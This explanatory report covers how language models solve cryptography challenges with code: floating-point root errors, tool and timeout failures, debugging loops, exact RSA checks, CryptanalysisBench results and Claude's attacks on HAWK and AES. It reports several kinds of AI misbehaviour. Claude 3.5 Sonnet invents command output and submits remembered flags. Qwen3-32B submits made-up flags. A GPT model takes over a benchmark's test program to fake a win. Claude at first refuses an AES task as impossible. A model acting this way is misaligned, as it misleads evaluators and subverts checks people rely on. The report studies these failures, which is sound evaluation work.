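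The cube root of a 300-digit ciphertext has 100 digits. Computing it in Python as `c ** (1/3)` gets only about the first 14 right, because Python rounds the exponent and the size of the ciphertext magnifies that error. Converting the result to an integer produces 100 digits that all look exact. If the message is text, 14 correct digits are enough for about five characters, so the output might begin with "UDCTF" and continue as gibberish, which a model could easily mistake for a decoding problem.

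Code that computes an integer's root in floating-point arithmetic is more dangerous with a 300-digit integer than with a 617-digit one. The smaller integer can be converted to a floating-point number, so the program runs and returns a wrong root, whereas the larger one is too big to convert and Python stops with an error.

Fermat's factoring method tests whether numbers are perfect squares, and using a floating-point square root for this can cause two kinds of error. One common test converts `math.sqrt(x)` to an integer and squares it to see if the result is x. For long numbers, this test nearly always fails even when x is a square, so the program misses the correct factors. Another test checks whether the root is a whole number. Every floating-point number above about 9 × 10^15 is whole, so any x with more than about 32 digits passes, and the program reports false factors on its first try.

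The function `math.isqrt` avoids both problems. Dickinson (2019), who proposed adding it to Python, described the integer square root as "quite easy to get wrong". Dickinson's documentation defines the result as the largest whole number whose square is at most n. For example, `isqrt(50)` is 7, so a program that needs an exact root still has to check whether 7 × 7 equals 50. Python has no matching function for cube roots, so a model needs to write an integer search or use a package such as gmpy2.

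### Missing packages and time limits

A program may fail because a package it needs isn't installed. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, read the logs of agents attempting an older set of challenges. Many agents failed because they couldn't fix errors installing packages their programs needed, such as `gmpy2` or `cryptography`. Even agents that had everything installed and wrote a complete program often failed to debug it.

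*EnIGMA*, a 2024 study by Abramovich, Udeshi and colleagues, tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that models struggled to download, install and run outside tools. The team therefore installed SageMath, sympy and RsaCtfTool in advance and showed the models examples of their use. This saves time but doesn't ensure that the model picks a suitable tool.

*Can Large Language Models reason?* (Taneva, 2026), another Delft thesis, describes an extreme case from its tests of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-32B on a small selection of easy AICrypto challenges. One challenge, Greek Cipher, was an English message with Greek letters in place of the Latin ones. The model recognized it as a substitution cipher and mentioned frequency analysis, which identifies letters by how often they occur. But it then tried to have Google Translate read the text as Greek, although it had no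 internet access, and kept trying after the calls failed. Claude Haiku 4.5 had solved the same challenge without tools in Iordache's tests.

Time limits cause failures that are harder to interpret. Taneva's system stopped any tool call after 120 seconds. On the same desktop processor, msieve could factor Stamm-Wilbrandt's 79-digit number in that time, but not the 100-digit one. A bare timeout message wouldn't show whether a program was close to finishing or had barely started.

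Ji and colleagues describe an agent that tried to factor an RSA modulus with general-purpose algorithms until it ran out of time. They say it should have looked the number up in an online database. A longer time limit might not have helped, because the agent had chosen the wrong tool.

Abramovich and colleagues made timeouts more informative by returning whatever a program had printed before it was stopped and telling models to print intermediate results during long searches. If a program trying 86,400 possible seeds has reached seed 20,000 after one minute, the model can calculate that the search needs about three more minutes. Their system could also stop a program that had printed nothing for a set time, which let productive searches continue.

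### Invented output and invented flags

After a program runs, the model should read the real output before it decides anything. Abramovich and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet often wrote a command, made up the output and continued from there, all in a single response. This happened in 48.4% of its runs on the NYU CTF challenges, 38.4% on InterCode-CTF and 10.2% on a set from the training site HackTheBox. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o never did this.

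In one run, the model invented the output of a command, and that output nearly matched the contents of a challenge file it had not opened. The command had the wrong file name, so it would have failed. The model then submitted the correct flag, apparently recalled from its training data, and the test counted the challenge as solved.

The researchers also tried deleting everything the model wrote after its first command, so that it had to wait for the real output. The model then solved 13 of 113 NYU CTF challenges, compared with 14 without the deletion, but four of those 14 flags appeared to come from memory. Preventing the invented output therefore reduced the model's real ability little or not at all, and the comparison is too small to show whether it helped.

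Inventing a command's output was a problem in 2024, and agent systems can prevent it by ending the model's turn as soon as it has written a command. This doesn't prevent a model from inventing the final answer. When Qwen3-32B was nearly out of time or turns, Taneva's system told it to submit its best attempt, and it sometimes submitted made-up flags. These included `CTF{example flag}` and `CTF{f4k3 fl4g f0r 3x4mpl3}`, and others that resembled real flags from past contests. The reminder probably encouraged this, since the model was told to submit something whether or not it had an answer.

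### Debugging and repeating

A model can use information from a failed program in its next attempt. To measure how much this helps, Voet ran GPT-5.2 on the same 74 challenges in a loop that let it read each error and try again, with up to 30 turns and 30 minutes per challenge. The table compares this loop with the single attempt and three more elaborate designs.

| Design | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
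| One attempt at the code | 22 | 29.7% |
| Debugging loop | 26 | 35.1% |
| Splits hard problems into parts | 25 | 33.8% |
| Plans all tool calls in advance | 23 | 31.1% |
| Ranks three plans before starting | 23 | 31.1% |

Voet ran each design once, and the debugging loop solved only four more challenges than the single attempt. The single attempt did better on classical ciphers, so it must have solved at least one challenge that the loop missed, which means the loop solved at least five that the single attempt missed. If the two designs were equally good, chance alone would split six challenges at least as unevenly as five to one about 22% of the time.

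Voet concludes that the loop helped the model fix its code but didn't give it new cryptographic ideas. This fits the results on RSA, where the standard attacks are well known and the loop did best, at 66.7%. The single attempts produced 33 code errors, but the loop brought a net gain of only four challenges, so many of the programs that crashed would probably not have found the flag even without the error.

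The model also used its turns inefficiently. It sometimes re-examined files whose contents it already had, or ran many small tests to see which SageMath functions were available. Voet suggests giving agents access to the SageMath documentation, which might prevent some of this.

More planning took more tokens or time without solving more challenges. On solved challenges, splitting problems into parts used 93% more tokens than the single attempt. Ranking three plans first took about 2.3 times as long, and 14 of the 74 runs timed out, compared with five for the debugging loop. Planning every tool call in advance suits cryptanalysis poorly because the result of one calculation often determines the next.

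All of these scores are low compared with the older model o3's 54.0% on the full AICrypto set, but o3 had more attempts at each challenge and more actions per attempt.

In Taneva's experiment, Qwen3-32B solved nothing when it had to answer directly, and still solved nothing when it could run Python and SageMath in up to ten attempts of 20 turns each. The model received a summary of the strategies it had already tried but often repeated them. One run spent three and a half hours on a long Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same amount and has only 25 possible keys. Some tool calls never ran because the model broke the required format and the system couldn't read them.

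Taneva concludes that open-weight models of about this size can't yet solve cryptographic challenges on their own. That is a broad conclusion from one model and a few challenges. The system also limited the model to 4,096 tokens of reasoning per turn. Another model's success would have shown that the system itself worked, but none succeeded. Taneva tried a 72-billion-parameter model, but it had a 16,384-token context limit, and the server rejected its requests once the record of earlier steps exceeded that limit.

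Abramovich and colleagues found a similar pattern in stronger models. Most successful runs took fewer than 20 turns, while failed ones most often took between 20 and 40. The models never gave up, and most failed runs ended only when they reached the $3 spending limit.

GPT-5.2, a leading model at the start of 2026, still called functions that don't exist and confused types. Detailed error counts for later models seem to be rare. GPT-5.5's Cybench results suggest that coding mistakes rarely stopped it, but Cybench only counts flags, so it doesn't measure how many programs failed along the way. Errors that Python reports are also much easier to correct than silent ones.

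### Exact checks of an answer

A program can catch many silent errors by testing its own answer. For RSA, two tests take almost no computing time. The first multiplies the factors and checks that the product equals the modulus (`p * q == n`). The second re-encrypts the recovered message and checks that the result equals the ciphertext (`pow(m, e, n) == c`). The table shows which errors each test catches.

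| Error | p × q = n | Encrypting again |
|---|---|---|
| A floating-point root gave false factors | Catches it | Catches it |
| The program inverted e mod n instead of mod φ | Misses it | Catches it |
| One of the factors isn't prime | Misses it | Usually catches it |
| The program contains the wrong ciphertext | Misses it | Misses it |
| The message was larger than the modulus | Misses it | Misses it |
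| The exponent shares a factor with φ | Misses it | Misses it |

The first test does not check the steps after factoring. In the example with the wrong inverse, the factors 11 and 17 are correct, but the decrypted message is 88. Encrypting 88 gives 11 instead of the ciphertext 44, which reveals the error.

The product can also be right when the factors are unsuitable. The trivial pair 1 × 187 passes the first test, so a program should also require both factors to be greater than 1. A less obvious case is 231 = 7 × 33, where 33 is 3 × 11. With e = 7, the message 2 encrypts to 128. A solver who treats 33 as prime gets φ = 6 × 32 = 192 and a private exponent of 55, which decrypts 128 to 65. Encrypting 65 reveals the error, because the result is 65 instead of 128, but testing both factors for primality would find it earlier. The factors should also differ, because the formula for φ is wrong when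 they are equal.

Neither test can detect a wrong input that the program uses throughout. If a model types the ciphertext as 45 instead of 44, the decryption gives 122, and encrypting 122 gives 45, so the results agree even though the message is wrong. The numbers for the test have to come from the original file.

Encrypting again also can't distinguish between messages that have the same ciphertext. With n = 187, the messages 22 and 209 both encrypt to 44, because 209 leaves a remainder of 22. So a message larger than the modulus can't be recovered from its ciphertext alone. An exponent that shares a factor with φ has a similar effect. With φ = 160 and e = 5, the messages 2, 19, 87, 138 and 172 all encrypt to 32. Some challenges use such an exponent deliberately, and the solver has to list all the candidates and see which one is readable text.

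A correct plaintext can also fail the re-encryption test, because RSA encryption in practice usually adds random padding to the message, so encrypting the same text twice gives different ciphertexts. For the test to work, the solver has to encrypt the padded number produced by decryption, before removing the padding.

The same idea works for other ciphers if the challenge includes its encryption program. For instance, running that program on the recovered secret reveals z3's shift error, because the incorrect solution 1011 produces 1110 instead of 0110. This is a better test than checking the solution in z3, which would apply the same faulty condition again.

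When z3 returns "unsat" or a search finds nothing, there is no answer to test, so the model can try its method on an example with a known solution. It can choose x = 1101, run the original program to get 1011, and use z3 to check whether that x meets the conditions. If it doesn't, the conditions are wrong. For an attack on RSA, the model can generate a key with the suspected weakness and check whether its program recovers the factors. An attack that fails on such a key probably has a bug, so its failure on the real key doesn't show that the key is sound.

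## What limits the strongest models when software does the arithmetic

The strongest models of 2026 find most of the weaknesses planted in capture-the-flag challenges. Schemes that cryptographers designed to be secure are a harder test. Software can still do the arithmetic, but the model can't be sure that a weakness exists, and the attack may be much longer than a few lines of Python.

### Schemes without planted weaknesses

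Researchers at ETH Zurich, Anthropic and other institutions published *CryptanalysisBench* in July 2026. It contains 191 ciphers, hash functions and other schemes, mostly from competitions that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held to choose new standards. Cryptographers had found practical attacks on 49 of them. For the other 142, the researchers knew of no attack fast enough to use in the test, so they also tried weakened versions, for example with shorter keys or fewer rounds (repetitions of a cipher's scrambling step).

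Each model had two hours on a computer with eight processor cores. It received the scheme's source code and could install other software, but the rules forbade looking up the scheme or known attacks on it. It had to submit a program that carried out the whole attack by itself, and the test system ran that program against freshly generated secrets. The program had to win at least 17 of 20 rounds where a guess would be right half the time, a score that guessing achieves about 0.1% of the time. A scheme counted as broken if either of two attempts succeeded.

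| Model | Practical attack known (49 schemes) | None known (142), full strength | None known (142), full or weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 12 | 61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 10 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 9 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 8 | 37 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 6 | 24 |

The last two columns overstate the models' success at finding new mathematics. Together the models broke 14 schemes at full strength, but ten of those attacks exploited bugs in the supplied code and two exploited gaps in the specification. Only the attacks on SpoC and KINDI exploited a flaw in the scheme's design.

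SpoC encrypts a message and adds a tag that reveals tampering. It puts the key into an internal state and scrambles that state with a public, reversible function. If there is nothing to encrypt or authenticate, one version of SpoC skips the first scrambling. An attacker can request the encryption of an empty message and of a one-block message, use the results to work out the whole state after a single scrambling, and run the function backwards to recover the key. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 found this attack separately, using the same two requests.

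KINDI is a method for agreeing on a shared key. Its designers had published a proof that only one ciphertext could lead to any given key, which let them leave out a slow safety check. Mythos 5 found that slightly altered ciphertexts could lead to the same key, and that the system's reactions to them revealed the secret. In both cases, exact arithmetic did not help with the difficult part, which was noticing what the designers had overlooked.

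### The right attack but no working program

When a model failed on a scheme with a known practical attack, its log usually showed that it had found the right weakness, and often that it had named or derived the intended attack before running out of time. The researchers don't list arithmetic errors among the common causes of failure.

Some models chose a harder goal than they needed. Claude Opus 4.8 failed on three schemes this way, while the other models broke them by forging a message. In other attempts, models handed the problem to a general-purpose solver that never finished. This was the main cause of failure for GLM-5.2. On a weakened version of the cipher SIMON, Opus 4.8 repeatedly worked out that it should use a specialized attack, but each time went back to a general solver.

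The researchers then gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours instead of two. It broke 47 of the 49 schemes with known attacks, up from 42. One of the 47 was SIKE, which took it 8.9 hours and which no model had broken in two. On the other schemes, counting each weakened version separately, it solved 57 tasks that it had failed in the two-hour run and failed 12 that it had solved. In about 49 of the 57, it had already located the weakness during the shorter run.

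The extra time went into finding better methods as well as writing code. For the scheme DME, the shorter run had derived the necessary formula but never programmed it, and the finished attack takes seconds. For a version of MQDSS, the shorter run had only found an attack needing 45 hours of processor time, which is more than five and a half hours even if split perfectly over eight cores. The longer run found a different method that finishes almost instantly.

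General tools worked well when the problem was small enough. FEAL-4 is an old four-round cipher that textbooks use to teach differential cryptanalysis. GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 and Sonnet 5 translated the cipher into constraints for the z3 solver instead of using that technique, and solved for the key from a few dozen encrypted messages.

All five models also broke RVB, whose secret is a whole number r. In simplified form, the attacker knows an angle θ and the value of cos(rθ). If θ is 50° and the inverse cosine gives 10°, then rθ must be 10° more or less than a whole number of turns. The smallest r that fits is 7, since 7 × 50° = 350°. For a long secret, the attacker needs the angles to many more digits than ordinary floating-point numbers hold, and uses lattice reduction instead of searching through candidates. Software can do the high-precision arithmetic and the lattice reduction once the model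 has recognized the problem.

General-purpose software was an obstacle in attacks on the Korean signature scheme AIMer. The attacker sees the results of combining one secret with many public values, called IVs, and each IV supplies more equations about the secret. The researchers tested six models with different numbers of IVs. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 succeeded with an unlimited supply, and Mythos 5 and the older Opus 4.7 succeeded with 150 and with 25. The successful models wrote their own compact equation solvers. When a model gave the same algebra to a general library such as SageMath, the arithmetic was exact, but the program ran out of its 20 gigabytes of memory or didn't finish.

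Some of the failures may come from the test setup. The instructions to the models warn that a frozen terminal is "the single most common reason runs fail". The terminal freezes when a model starts a long calculation in the foreground and can't interrupt it. With a better interface, the same models might avoid some of these failures.

### Knowledge, habit or implementation

Researchers give different explanations for the failures that remain when models can run software. Their evidence comes from different models and tasks.

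| Explanation | Source | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing specialist knowledge | Liu and colleagues | Mainly GPT-5.1 | 9 hard CTF challenges, then 52 older and 33 live ones |
| Reliance on familiar attacks | Wang and colleagues | 17 models from 2024 and 2025 | 150 CTF challenges |
| Difficulty of implementation | *CryptanalysisBench* | 5 models from 2026 | 191 published schemes |

Liu and colleagues base the knowledge explanation on GPT-5.1's results for nine difficult challenges, each of which relies on a technique from a research paper. They tested the model with the full paper, with only the abstract, and with neither. Its reasoning was judged against experts' solutions, and another language model scored its code against reference programs.

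| What GPT-5.1 received | Correct approach | Average code score |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge only | 2 of 9 | 9% |
| Challenge and abstract | 4 of 9 | 13% |
| Challenge and full paper | 9 of 9 | 50% |

The paper clearly helped, but the choice of challenges favored that result. Even with the full paper, the average code score was only 50%. On two challenges, implementation failures kept it to 15% or less, because the model tended to write complicated algorithms from scratch instead of using tested ones.

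Liu and colleagues' complete agent, KryptoPilot, gives the knowledge explanation less support, since web research helped it solve only three more of the 52 challenges. If only three challenges had different outcomes with and without web research, all three would favor the same version by chance a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues attributed the remaining failures mainly to choosing the wrong kind of attack and planning badly across several stages. The agent also had trouble with statistical attacks, which build up evidence over many attempts, because it treated each attempt as if it should give a clear answer.

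This is close to the view of Wang and colleagues, whose experts read failed attempts and concluded that models tend to apply familiar attacks mechanically instead of analyzing the problem. They give examples but don't count how many failures this tendency explains. Newer models have since done much better on similar challenges. In the attacks on SpoC and KINDI, 2026 models also found weaknesses that nobody had published.

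*CryptanalysisBench* tested the knowledge explanation more directly by repeating the tests on the 49 schemes with a description of the known attack in the model's folder. Opus 4.8's successes rose from 36 to 45, Sonnet 5's from 37 to 40 and Mythos 5's from 42 to 44. The description mostly helped by pointing to an easier goal, but it could also mislead. Sonnet 5 had forged a signature for the scheme pqsigrm in seconds without the description, but after reading it, the model attempted the published key recovery and didn't finish. In nearly half of the successes, the model never opened the description, so some of the improvement may be chance.

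Mythos 5 broke two more schemes when given the known attack and five more when given extra time. This makes implementation the best-supported explanation of what limits the strongest model in the test, at least for schemes that cryptographers have already broken. Results from the older Sonnet 4.5 also support this explanation, since it often named the correct attack but submitted a placeholder or a search that could never finish.

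AIMer is an exception. Cryptographers published the best attack on it in May 2026, after the training data of all six models ended, and no model rediscovered the main method. Every model failed with 15 IVs, even though that method takes about an hour, so the missing idea seems to have mattered more than the time needed to program it. The failures with 11 IVs are less informative, because the published attack takes about 33 hours, far beyond the benchmark's usual two-hour limit.

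The explanations also overlap, because a faster program often requires new mathematics. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reported in November 2026 that an internal model had broken several more of the schemes that had no known practical attack. For LOCKER, the model's achievement was mostly mathematical. It reduced the table of equations from 42 petabytes to 58 megabytes, a factor of more than 700 million, and the attack then ran in two seconds. Earlier models had only exploited a bug in LOCKER's code.

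It is harder to tell why a model fails on schemes that remain unbroken, because it may have missed an attack or there may be no practical attack.

### Sixty hours on HAWK and a week on AES

Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found two attacks that show what a model can do with far more time and money. Anthropic announced them on July 28, 2026, and its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the cost of each at roughly $100,000.

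HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a recipient check who sent a message. It was a candidate for a NIST standard and had survived two rounds of expert review. Several copies of Claude worked together to attack it, using Python, Sage and published research. A researcher who was not an expert in lattices managed the project. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours.

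The attack uses a symmetry of HAWK's lattice, which is a transformation that moves every lattice point onto a lattice point and keeps all distances the same, as a quarter turn does to a square grid. Earlier research had proved that a suitable symmetry would help an attacker if it could be found efficiently, but not whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice. Claude found one, which reduced the estimated number of operations needed to recover a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

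The attack on HAWK still becomes exponentially harder as keys grow, so larger versions remain impractical to break. But HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security, making it much less appealing. The newsletter qtonicquantum reports that the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the public announcement. They had known about the attack since June. HAWK was not in use anywhere, and the attack doesn't affect other lattice schemes.

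The second attack is on AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. AES-128 has ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin remains. Claude improved an attack on seven-round AES-128, which does not affect the full cipher.

The earlier attack stores intermediate results in a very large table and looks for matches. At one stage, it tries 256 possible values and looks each one up. Claude designed a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so one lookup is enough. As a simpler example, adding the same unknown amount to every number in a list doesn't change the differences between them. The lists 3, 8, 10 and 7, 12, 14 both have differences of 5 and 2, so comparing differences avoids having to guess the amount. Claude's fingerprint takes longer to compute, but together with other improvements it made the attack 200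 to 800 times faster.

The models in both projects had research papers, tools and plenty of time, so neither project isolates one cause of failure. But both show how easily a model can give up too early. One copy of Claude dismissed the main idea behind the HAWK attack as infeasible before another made it work. On AES, Claude at first refused to look for an improvement because it considered the task impossible, and later tried to switch to another cipher. The researcher offered no cryptographic ideas in reply and only demanded new, publishable research. This behavior fits Wang and colleagues' concern about familiar patterns better than a lack of knowledge.

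### Checking an attack that is too costly to run

The two results took very different amounts of work to confirm.

| | HAWK-256 | Seven-round AES |
|---|---|---|
| Time Claude took | About 60 hours, including checks | About a week |
| Requirements | Under four hours on a 96-core server | About 2^105 chosen messages |
| How people could check it | Run the program and see if it recovers a key | Work through the method and count its operations |
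| Human checking | Comparatively easy | Nearly a month for two researchers |

The running time for HAWK comes from SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). If running time scales with the estimated amount of computation, the older attack would take about 28,000 years on the same server.

The AES attack would take far longer than that. Encrypting 2^105 messages at a billion per second would take more than a quadrillion years. Researchers can test individual steps by computer, but they have to work out the total amount of work by reasoning. If they undercounted it by a factor of 800, the improvement could disappear, and no test run would reveal the error. Anthropic says its researchers, who were not cryptographers, spent several hundred hours learning enough to check the result and prepare the paper.

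Another of Claude's attacks is fast enough to test by running it. The best published attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of the cipher LEA needed 2^98 pairs of messages. Claude's needs fewer than 2^30 messages (about a billion) and takes under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic had not finished analyzing why the attack works less well for some keys, but was already confident in it because it could choose a random key and watch the program recover that key.

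Even this kind of check is convincing only if the model can't reach the secret or the scoring. In an early version of *CryptanalysisBench*, a GPT model took over the program that ran the test and set up a fake copy that reported a win, which the test system accepted.

When nobody can run an attack, a formal proof can do part of the checking. In the programming language Lean, a computer can verify every step of such a proof. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) warns that a proof of this kind depends heavily on how the theorem is worded. For example, a proof could correctly count an attack's steps but assume that each lookup in an impossibly large table takes no resources. The result would be true but show little about the resources the attack really needs.

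The same issue arises with Anthropic's November quantum attack on lattice problems. No one can test the attack by running it, because it would take far more than 2^1000 operations even against the weakest settings of the current standards. Anthropic supplied Lean proofs, which establish that the results follow from their formal statements. According to Martin, only AI models had compared those statements with the claims in the papers.

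Where possible, it is easier to ask the model for a small piece of evidence that anyone can check exactly, such as a factor of an RSA modulus. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) describes agents that had to supply such evidence for every weakness they reported, along with a control to help rule out a false alarm. A researcher then judged what the evidence proved. The project found failures in eight published constructions. In one, two different readable messages of the same length produced the same hash, which a reader can confirm by hashing both messages.

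Outsiders have no such evidence for the weaknesses in internet cryptography that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December. OpenAI says the companies consulted the US government on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods. Other cryptographers therefore cannot yet run the attacks or check the reasoning behind them.
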